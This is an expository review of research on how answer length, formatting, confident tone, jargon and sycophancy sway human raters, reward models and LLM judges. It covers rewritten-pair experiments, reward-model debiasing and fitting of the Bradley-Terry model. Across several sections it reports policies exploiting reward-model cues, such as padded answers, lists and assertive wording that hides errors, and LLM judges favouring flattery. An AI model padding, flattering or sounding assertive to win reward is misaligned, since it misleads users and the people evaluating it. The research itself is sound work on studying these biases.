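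*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct test of length. In the second experiment, 179 Americans read language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers varied the explanation that came with each answer, so different participants saw different versions for the same question. Long explanations had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", with no reasons.

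In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were more confident in language models' answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a participant rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would give 0.5. The data favored no difference between the two by about four to one. The models' own internal probabilities did much better in the first experiment, at about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were reliable that people couldn't get from the explanations.

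Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects. In the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The experiment measured confidence that an answer was correct, and a person might think an answer correct without preferring it. Still, it isolates length better than the regressions on votes, because the answer stayed the same while the explanation grew.

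However, it was reasonable for participants to rely on the wording. They were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am sure", which makes sense if the wording reflects the model's certainty. In most of the experiment it didn't, because the researchers had assigned the wording regardless of how certain the model was. When they analyzed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than participants in the first experiment, who had seen the models' default explanations. In terms of the lens model, participants used the cue in the same way throughout, and their judgments improved when it became a better guide to accuracy.

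A confident tone can hide errors too. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told five language models to sound cautious and uncertain, told them to sound authoritative and persuasive, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

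| Tone | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Length probably contributed to the real difference in errors, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind and did not claim to be unbiased, so their error rates are rough. But the error rates the crowdworkers reported fell as the researchers' rose, which is hard to explain if the crowdworkers were checking the facts.

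In Search Arena, answers with more citations did better in the votes, with a weight of 0.209. Answers to factual lookups contained 5.7 citations on average, so a voter who wanted to check both answers had about eleven to follow up. To test whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and had a language model label each cited page as supporting the claim it was cited for, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. The number of contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect.

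These weights are correlations, and an answer with more citations of any kind usually makes more claims, which voters may like for their own sake. The irrelevant category also included pages that were only loosely related to the claim, and claims that departed slightly from their source. With the number of citations held fixed, voters preferred answers that cited technology sites and community blogs, and were less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. They may have found Wikipedia too general or out of date for their questions. But voters can see a source's name without opening the page, so the name could be another easy cue. The study found little sign that voters check whether the page supports the claim.

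### Does one impression affect every rating?

Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of a halo effect by pairing prompts with answers that the same model had written to different prompts. Raters should mark such an answer down for relevance, but it is no more likely than the model's other answers to repeat itself or contain a false statement. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of what the prompt had asked for. The raters correctly marked the mismatched answers as irrelevant and did not report more repetition, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory.

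Some of this may be confusion rather than a halo. When a summary describes the wrong news article, a rater may call it factually incorrect because it doesn't match the article on the screen. Confusion explains the self-contradictions less convincingly, since a rater can find those only by comparing one part of the answer with another. The misplaced answers did worse on qualities that take effort to assess, but no worse on repetition or refusal, which are easier to see. Raters seem to rely on their overall impression when they can't quickly judge a quality directly.

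The evidence that length creates such an impression is weaker. PRISM's participants perceived longer answers as more factual, and Chen and colleagues found that they also perceived answers with lists and headings as slightly more creative. A list does little to make its content creative, so a halo is a plausible explanation, but these are correlations. The misplaced answers made a bad impression because they were irrelevant, not because of their length. Lengthening answers without adding content, then collecting separate ratings of several qualities, would test the halo explanation more directly.

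### Do experts and more careful raters judge differently?

If raters rely on cues because checking takes effort, those who check more carefully or already know the subject should rely on cues less. A study by Hosking and colleagues provides some support for this. The researchers found many more factual errors than the crowdworkers did, and a confident tone did not make the researchers report fewer. They did not specialize in the texts' subjects, so the difference probably came more from care than from knowledge.

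Asking ordinary raters to look for errors also changed their judgments. Some crowdworkers checked a text for specific errors before giving an overall score, while others gave only the overall score. For almost every type of error, the checkers' overall scores were more strongly related to the errors. Checking took longer, so these workers were also paid twice as much per pair. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of extra time from that of being told what to look for.

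People with deeper knowledge may be harder to persuade. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts judged whether answers were relevant, then reviewed cases where a language model's judgment differed from theirs. After reading the model's explanation, they could keep their own judgment, switch to the model's, or accept both as reasonable. People with general expertise in the field switched significantly more often than those with deep expertise in the exact subject. But the deep experts were no more likely to keep their own judgment, and mostly accepted both as reasonable.

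None of these comparisons varied the length of the answers, so they show only that care and knowledge make people less dependent on tone and on a model's reasoning. Expertise could even make people more dependent on length. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compared 50 explanations that experts gave for their choices with 50 from the crowdworkers who rated the WebGPT answers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy almost twice as often (36 mentions to 20) and completeness twice as often, while the crowdworkers were more likely to mention conciseness and specificity. PRISM showed that people's explanations are an unreliable guide to what influenced them, but a rater who notices what an answer leaves out will sometimes have a good reason to choose the longer one.

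## How far do reward-model scores depart from human ratings?

To test whether length affects a reward model's scores more than it affects human judgments, researchers need both for the same pairs of answers, and the answers in each pair should differ in little besides length. Bharadwaj and colleagues built such pairs for five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. They define vagueness as touching on many aspects of a subject without saying much about any of them, which is very close to apparent thoroughness.

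### Changing one feature at a time

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions containing an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a good answer has to be specific. GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to increase the feature. For length, they instructed it to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

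A language model asked to change one feature of a text may also change others, such as the smoothness of the wording. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewritten text, this time reducing the feature, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing the first with the original. Any side effects of rewriting should be present in both.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the human label. Online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the features. The researchers who designed the test judged vagueness because the questions required specialist knowledge. Four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection of comparisons called Skywork, scored the same pairs. The study also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judges, meaning language models prompted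 to choose the better answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures:

skew = (1/N) × Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | mᵢ − hᵢ |

N is the number of pairs. For pair i, mᵢ is 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and 0 if it doesn't. Likewise, hᵢ is 1 if the human majority chose that version, and 0 if it didn't. Skew is therefore the share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher, and miscalibration is the share in which mᵢ and hᵢ differ. The human skew is the average of hᵢ, and a good reward model's skew should be close to it.

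A reward model can match the human skew and still be miscalibrated. Suppose that out of ten pairs, people prefer the longer version in pairs 1, 2 and 3, and the model scores it higher in pairs 4, 5 and 6. Both have a skew of 30%, but they disagree on six of the ten pairs, so miscalibration is 60%.

On average across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They favored the longer version in 60.1% of the length pairs, while people favored it in 33.7%. They favored the version with more jargon in 47.5% of the jargon pairs, while people favored it in 20.9%. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. A scorer that always chose the plainer version would have disagreed with people on only about a fifth of the jargon pairs.

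Structure had by far the largest skew, at 89.5%, but the lowest miscalibration, at about 15%, because people chose the list about as often as the reward models did. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time, yet the two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. The LLM judges chose the more agreeable version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. They disagreed with people most on length and vagueness, so a developer who replaces a reward model with an LLM judge may still reward answers for seeming thorough, and may reward flattery more than before.

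Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between the two versions with which version was chosen. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They describe the features as almost three times as predictive of the model's preferences, but the change of sign seems more important, because it means the model tended to prefer versions with more of these features while people slightly preferred versions with less.

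The reward models' training data contained only some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list. When only one answer contained jargon, they chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that raters may have disliked jargon more in the rewritten pairs because it was easier to notice when little else differed.

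The human labels for length are less reliable than they appear from these percentages. The researchers scored agreement as 1 when all three people made the same choice and as two-thirds when the vote was two to one. The average for length was 71.9%, so only about one pair in six was unanimous. If three people chose at random between the longer version, the shorter version and a tie, about one in seven of the pairs with a majority for either version would be unanimous. The overall lean towards shorter versions is clear, but the label on any single pair may depend on which three people judged it. Some of the measured disagreement on length is therefore noise that no scorer could predict. Skew is less affected, but it counts even a tiny lead in score as a full preference, so it can exaggerate how strongly a reward model favors a feature.

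### Retraining on rewritten losers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models by training them further. They took comparisons from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, which was still labeled the loser. A reward model that learns from such pairs should stop treating the feature as a sign of quality. The researchers created 500 to 1,000 pairs for each feature and added some ordinary comparisons for structure and jargon.

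Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores barely changed on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. The effect varied widely between features, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
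| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The fix worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer version much less often, but their agreement with people hardly improved. They couldn't learn from the new pairs when people prefer a longer answer, because the lengthened answer was the rejected one in every pair.

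Disagreement with people increased for sycophancy and structure, although both intervals include zero. The intervals are probably too wide, because the calculation treats the results before and after training as separate samples when they come from the same pairs. Before this training, the reward models favored lists about as often as people did and agreeable answers slightly less often, so training them against those features moved them further from people. A developer who uses this method therefore needs to know how much people like a feature before training a reward model against it.

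Training against length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results. The skew for length fell to 45.2%, still above the human figure of 33.7%, and the skew for jargon fell to about 23%, close to the human figure for jargon. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average.

### Newer reward models that penalize verbose answers

Other reward models have the opposite problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on grade-school math problems, which have objectively correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, attempted each problem 100 times. For each problem, the researchers picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then had Llama rewrite the correct solution at two or three times the length, adding explanation but keeping the same answer. These verbose versions averaged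 477 words.

The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise correct solution and then the verbose one. A reward model unaffected by verbosity would do equally well in both cases. The table gives the percentages for the original reward models and for the same models after an intervention that removed information about length.

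| Reward model | Concise, original | Verbose, original | Concise, length removed | Verbose, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect solutions were about the same length. It reached 83.7% on verbose solutions without getting better at recognizing correct math. It scored the much longer solution higher, and in this test the longer solution was always the correct one.

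The four newer models did 7.5 to 25 points worse when the correct solution was verbose. The AllenAI model preferred the wrong solution to the concise correct one in 18.8% of cases and to the verbose correct one in 43.8%. Its developers, like those of the Skywork models, had selected their training data to avoid a preference for verbose answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that these efforts can overcorrect, which is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of the same reward model trained with and without the selected data. They also say they checked the original solutions for correctness, but don't mention checking the verbose rewrites. If Llama introduced mistakes while adding explanation, part of the apparent penalty for length would be a justified penalty for errors.

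The intervention changes how a trained reward model uses its internal representation of an answer. Just before the last layer computes a score, the model has turned the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions, did the same for concise ones and subtracted the second average from the first. After scaling, the result is a direction p of length 1 that points from concise towards verbose. They then replaced h with

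h′ = h − (p · h) p

This subtracts from h its component along p. The last layer computes the score from what remains, without retraining. The same operation can lower the scores of verbose answers in one reward model and raise them in another, because it removes that direction's effect on the score whether the model was rewarding verbosity or penalizing it.

With the effect of length removed, the accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions almost disappeared in DeBERTa, but its accuracy was then slightly below chance on both, so its scores were not useful for judging these solutions. In the AllenAI model, the gap shrank from 25 points to 6.4, with no loss of accuracy on concise solutions. The change in the Skywork Llama model was small and not statistically significant.

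The intervention helped less on other tests. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the public test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to math problems that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. The average share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions with an automatic judge that corrects for length, the researchers calculated a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to the same prompts. For four of the five reward models, the answers picked after the intervention beat those picked before it. The AllenAI model's new picks won only 46.2% of the time, even though it had shown the largest penalty on verbose math. Some of what the intervention removed may have been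 useful for open-ended questions.

### Natural length and padding

In PRISM, length had the largest weight of any measured feature, but in the rewritten pairs, people chose the longer version only a third of the time. PRISM's models each wrote their own reply, so a longer answer often contained a fact or reason that a shorter one lacked. For the rewritten pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only the length, so the extra words added much less information. Someone who wants more information and dislikes padding would favor the longer answer in PRISM and the shorter one in the rewritten pairs. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with an LLM judge, which preferred detailed answers, but not repetitive ones, to normal answers.

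Fein and colleagues' results suggest that newer reward models also respond differently to natural length and padding. For the best-of-64 test, a small Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each math problem without any instruction about length. The four newer reward models neither favored nor penalized longer solutions to the same problem (the correlation between score and length was between −0.02 and +0.03). But they gave correct solutions lower scores after Llama had deliberately expanded them. The cause may be the padding or only the extreme length, since the expanded solutions were almost three times as long as the originals and natural solutions probably varied less.

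The correlation between answer length and reward-model score depends heavily on which answers researchers compare. Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, it was between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models. Part of this may come from differences between prompts, since some kinds of prompt may receive both longer answers and higher scores. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation was between −0.06 and +0.13. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so these smaller figures are more relevant to it.

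PRISM and the rewritten pairs can't be compared much more closely than this. PRISM's answers were so short that one more sentence could make a real difference. Its participants rated answers to their own questions, while the workers who judged the rewritten pairs chose between answers to strangers' questions in a task designed to take three or four minutes. PRISM's length weight also includes the effect of any unmeasured content that tends to come with length, while the rewritten pairs were meant to exclude that content.

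In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the short version says that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, all in one clumsy sentence. A reader who chose the short version may have disliked the clumsy wording rather than the length. Neither study varies content and wording separately, so neither directly shows that people like content and dislike padding, although that is the best explanation of the two results.

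The two experiments with rewritten answers also seem to disagree about reward models. The ones that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested leaned towards longer answers, while four of the five in Fein and colleagues' study penalized them. But the studies tested different reward models, and the newer Skywork models were trained on a later collection of data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used everyday questions, while Fein and colleagues used math. Most importantly, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the scores with human choices, whereas Fein and colleagues compared them with the correct answer and didn't ask people which solution they preferred. People preferred the shorter version in two-thirds of the everyday pairs, so a reward model that scores a padded correct solution below a concise correct one may well agree with them. The penalty is clearly an error when it is large enough to rank a wrong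 solution above a correct one. The direction of the bias differs between reward models, so a developer has to test whether its own model favors long answers.

### When people choose the shorter answer

Researchers can avoid the side effects of rewriting by looking for natural answers in which length and human preference conflict. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from a public collection of 140,000 Arena votes. They selected 1,000 pairs, all in English and none about code, in which the voter preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. On average, five public reward models scored the voter's choice higher in only 32.8% of pairs, with a range of 20.3% to 50.7%.

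This shows that reward models often choose the longer answer when a person didn't, but it doesn't show that they favor length more than people do. The test includes only pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that favored length exactly as much as the average voter would also do badly on it. Some of the votes are probably also close to random, as the repeated comparisons in the ChatGPT study suggest.

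The same problem affects the researchers' reported improvement. They edited the last layer of each reward model to reduce its reliance on features such as length, formatting and confidence, which raised average agreement on the test to 50.8%. But a scorer that always chose the shorter answer would get 100%, so a weaker preference for length could raise agreement without any better judgment of quality. The researchers partly guarded against this by limiting how much accuracy each edit could lose on ordinary comparisons. Results for pairs in which the voter chose the longer answer would make the improvement easier to interpret.

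In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) asked two LLM judges, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, to judge pairs of conversations that people had already compared. The models usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with those who had chosen the shorter one. The researchers based a bias score on this difference in agreement, with zero meaning no difference. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

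They concluded that GPT-4 favored longer answers more than people did. However, people in this dataset also tended to choose the longer answer, and a shared preference can produce such a gap. Suppose people and a judge each choose the longer answer 60% of the time, independently of each other. The judge will agree with 60% of people's choices of the longer answer and 40% of their choices of the shorter one, a gap of 0.2, even though its preference for length is the same as theirs. Comparing the two preferences directly, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with rewritten pairs, avoids this problem.

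### Answers of similar quality

A reward model may judge answers well when one is clearly better but poorly when two are about equally good. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using far more ratings per answer than most datasets have. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They also had 25 people compare the answers in each of 500 pairs, then correlated the human ratings with the scores of six reward models and four LLM judges.

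The correlations were significantly lower among answers that people rated as similar in quality and among answers on which people disagreed. Some decline is inevitable, because when answers vary little in quality, an error of the same size lowers the correlation more. Disagreement among raters also makes their average less certain. The result therefore shows that reward-model scores are less informative about which of these answers people would prefer, but not that the models make larger errors on them.

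Group methods such as GRPO compare several answers to the same prompt, many of which may be about equally good. If people see little difference in quality between them, length, formatting or anything else that affects the score can determine which answers training reinforces. Jiang and colleagues did not test which features caused the differences in score, but even a small weight on length could decide the order when the answers would otherwise score the same.

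## Why does a reward model exaggerate a slight human preference?

A reward model ranks the same pair of answers the same way every time, so a small difference in score can decide their order. Raters disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier choices. A slight preference can therefore look larger in a reward model than in its raters, even when the model has learned it exactly. Reward models also learn preferences that are too strong, and give weight to length that no rater gave it.

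### Fixed scores and divided raters

Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and raters choose the longer one 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula reproduces that percentage when the longer answer leads by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

A reward model that fits the raters perfectly gives the longer answer this lead in every such pair. If a researcher records only which answer scored higher, the model prefers the longer answer 100% of the time. If the researcher also asks three people about each pair and records the majority's choice, the longer answer wins in

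0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.57

of the pairs. A majority of 25 people would choose it in about 69% of pairs, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. The human figure depends on how many people judge each pair, although their preference is the same throughout.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures, skew and miscalibration, that depend only on which answer scored higher. In this example, the perfectly fitted model has a skew of 100% against a human skew of 57%, and it disagrees with the majority of three raters on 43% of pairs. If raters were split 70 to 30, it would still disagree with the majority on 22%. A perfect reward model would therefore not have reduced the average disagreement of 39.4% to zero. How much would have remained depends on how closely people were split, and three votes per pair are too few to show that. Noise also weakens correlations, so a feature will predict a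 reward model's fixed choices better than people's variable ones, even if the model and people give that feature the same weight.

But a fixed score can only exaggerate the majority's preference, not reverse it. In the rewritten pairs, people usually preferred the shorter version and the one with less jargon. A reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would probably have chosen the longer version and the one with more jargon even less often than people did. The tested models chose them much more often, so their error must have another cause.

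A fairer comparison would convert each score difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and check it against the share of people who chose the higher-scoring answer. A 0.20 lead for the longer answer would then be correct if about 55% of people preferred it. This requires many raters per pair, such as the 25 that Jiang and colleagues used.

Whether the exaggeration matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. Best-of-n selection uses only their order, so among equally good answers, it always picks the one with a lead of 0.20. The lead is also the same whether every rater slightly prefers the longer answer or 55% strongly prefer it and 45% strongly prefer the shorter one. In the second case, almost half of users would always get the answer they like less.

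### Credit for qualities that the model can't check

Omitted-variable bias occurs when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, and features that correlate with that variable receive some of its weight. This can affect reward models because length is easy to detect, while checking a claim takes knowledge that the model may lack.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair longer than the other, and care only about correctness. If only one answer is correct, they choose it 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2. Otherwise they choose at random.

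| Which answer is correct | Pairs | Pairs in which the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer one | 40 | 35.2 |
| Only the shorter one | 20 | 2.4 |
| Both or neither | 40 | 20.0 |
| Total | 100 | 57.6 |

The longer answer wins almost 58% of the time, although no rater cared about length. Correctness raises an answer's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, and the longer answer is the only correct one 20 percentage points more often than the shorter one is (40% versus 20%). Multiplying these two differences gives the excess over 50%, about 7.6 points.

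A reward model that always identifies the correct answer would learn a weight of 2 for correctness and 0 for length. If it can detect only length, the best fit scores the longer answer higher by ln(57.6/42.4), or about 0.31. If it detects a random half of the differences in correctness, length still gets a weight of about 0.19.

For these 100 pairs, a scorer that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones will do better by choosing the longer answer than by guessing. But if a language model pads its answers without making them more accurate, a reward model that relies on length will still give them the extra 0.31.

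Omitted variables can also strengthen any reliance on length that the reward model learns from its raters. When raters notice a mistake that the model can't recognize, it may attribute to length some of the preference that was due to accuracy. The model can then weight length more heavily than the raters do, even though it predicts their choices as well as its abilities allow.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if an answer's expected true quality doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and the other measured features. In the example, length is spurious if correctness is one of those features and relevant if it isn't. A reward model that became better at recognizing errors should therefore rely less on length, even without a direct correction for length. The math test by Fein and colleagues fits this prediction. DeBERTa, which couldn't recognize correct solutions, strongly favored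 long ones, while the four newer models, which were much better at recognizing correct solutions, did not. But the newer models' developers had also selected training data to avoid that preference, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of the problem. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then used it to score 4,000 answers. Longer answers tended to score higher. The researchers described length as a confounding factor that correlates with what raters want, and warned that a reward model could exploit it and still do almost perfectly on a held-out test set, where the same correlation holds. They assumed this causal structure and did not test it by varying length and quality separately. Their proposed remedy also assumed that length is easy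 to learn. They trained a much smaller reward model alongside the main one, using deliberately noisy input so that the smaller model would pick up the effect of length, and then discarded the smaller model.

### How the score changes with length

The effect of extra words may depend on how long an answer already is, but the example considers only the difference in length between two answers. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* as the first step of a correction method. They trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 pairs from the same Anthropic collection, then trained a small network to predict the score from token count alone.

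Up to about 100 tokens, the predicted score rose almost in a straight line. Beyond that it rose much more slowly, and in some cases it fell slightly. This fits the omitted-variable account if a second sentence supplies a missing fact more often than a tenth does. But the plotted curve ends at around 300 tokens, so it doesn't show how the scores behave for the much longer answers that current chat models often write.

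The curve also pools answers to different prompts, whose scores aren't comparable, so part of its shape may reflect which prompts happened to receive both long answers and high scores rather than the effect of length. The same applies to the 4,000 answers that Shen and colleagues scored.

In the test set that Zhao and colleagues used, people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The uncorrected Qwen reward model agreed with them in 80.7% of those pairs and in 56.9% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer. For Gemma, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%. Qwen therefore scored the longer answer higher in about 65% of all pairs, and Gemma in about 69%. Fixed scores alone would be expected to raise the share somewhat above 58%, so the gap doesn't by itself show that either model gave length too much weight.

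### Many reward models fit the same comparisons

Suppose that in every training pair the longer answer is also the only correct one, and raters choose it 88% of the time. A reward model can fit these choices equally well with a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on length, 0 on correctness and 2 on length, or 1 on each. More pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between these weights. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that comparisons leave the reward underdetermined at any sample size, and that an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

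The three solutions differ when they score a long wrong answer against a short correct one. A model that weighs only correctness scores the short answer higher by 2, a model that weighs only length scores the long one higher by 2, and a model that weighs both equally gives them the same score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* how much reward models trained on the same data can differ. They trained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times with different random seeds. They then trained five reward models from each version, again changing only the seed. This gave them 25 reward models, and they repeated the process for three model sizes and three tasks.

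On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But when two models from different initial training runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on both tasks. As reinforcement learning trained the policy on one model's scores, the models' rankings of the policy's answers diverged further, especially when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weak.

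Random differences like these can't explain why reward models tend to err in the same direction. If chance alone set the length weight, some models would overrate long answers and others would underrate them, and averaging several models would cancel most of the error. Averaging did help. When the largest reward models picked the best summary from a set of candidates, a single model's picks beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. With the average score of five models from the same initial training run, the figure was 87.3%, and with five from different runs it was 90%. (The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of their errors.)

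But all the models shared some errors, which averaging did not remove. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the policy's answers, whether Eisenstein and colleagues used the average of five reward models or any of three individual ones. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries raters had preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they had rejected.

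On the third task, the models had learned from labels of whether one text follows from another, and the researchers used the models' scores to make news summaries more factual. This time the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that writing short summaries was a simple strategy that every model rewarded. Reward models therefore don't seem to inherently prefer length. They tend to learn whichever easy cue correlates with the labels, and models trained on the same labels tend to learn the same cue. In the researchers' explanation, such models disagree about close cases but may make the same mistake about answers far from anything in their training data.

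### How little biased data is enough?

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how many biased comparisons it takes to change a reward model. They started from UltraFeedback, a public collection labeled by GPT-4, and removed every comparison that contained the format they were studying. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for that format, always labeling the formatted version as the winner. They tested each reward model on 200 other pairs of the same kind. A model with no preference would choose the formatted version 50% of the time.

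| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The collection had about 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs at most. So few pairs could have such a large effect because nothing else differed between the two answers in each pair, and the rest of the data contained no lists that might have taught the model otherwise. Ordinary data are messier, so although the experiment shows how easily a reward model can acquire a preference, it doesn't show that real reward models acquire theirs this way. Like skew, the percentages don't measure how large the lead is.

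The same sensitivity helps explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues could reduce a reward model's preference for jargon with at most 1,000 rewritten pairs. Removing the data that causes a bias is less practical. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing bold text or lists, they lost 57% of the data, and the resulting reward model was worse at recognizing good answers.

A reward model trained on the unmodified UltraFeedback data chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Yet fewer than 2% of the answers in UltraFeedback contain bold text, and Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in its labels than in the other collections they examined. They suggest this is because GPT-4 graded each answer on four qualities, such as truthfulness, and the grades were then averaged into a label.

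The length gap was smaller in UltraFeedback too, where preferred answers averaged 198 words and rejected ones 175. In a collection of human votes from Chatbot Arena, the averages were 192 and 160. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 made a single overall choice, they were 325 and 239. The collections contain different prompts and answers, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the labeler, but they give no reason to assume that language-model labels always favor length more than human labels do.

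### Who labeled the data?

Calling the result an exaggerated human preference assumes that people supplied the labels. For the Skywork collection, which many public reward models have used, most of the labels came from another model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, give the sources of its 81,973 pairs:

| Source | Share of pairs | Who or what chose the winner |
|---|---|---|
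| Magpie (four sets) | 72.6% | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8.8% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 8.2% | A rule about refusals |

Only the 8.8% from HelpSteer2 clearly reflects people's judgments of which answer was more helpful. The developers also list the annotators of WildGuardMix as human, which would bring the human share to 17%, but they built its pairs by a rule, preferring the refusal for a harmful prompt and the answer that complies for a harmless one.

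Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices in their sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons as human, including the 65.5% preference for lists. If their sample had a similar mix of sources, ArmoRM made most of those choices. (They used version 0.2 of the collection, whose composition may differ somewhat.) The preference for lists in the training data may therefore not have come from human raters. ArmoRM is not an obvious source either, because in Zhang and colleagues' test it chose bold text 98% of the time but lists only 50.5%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the successor collection, which people and AI models also curated together.

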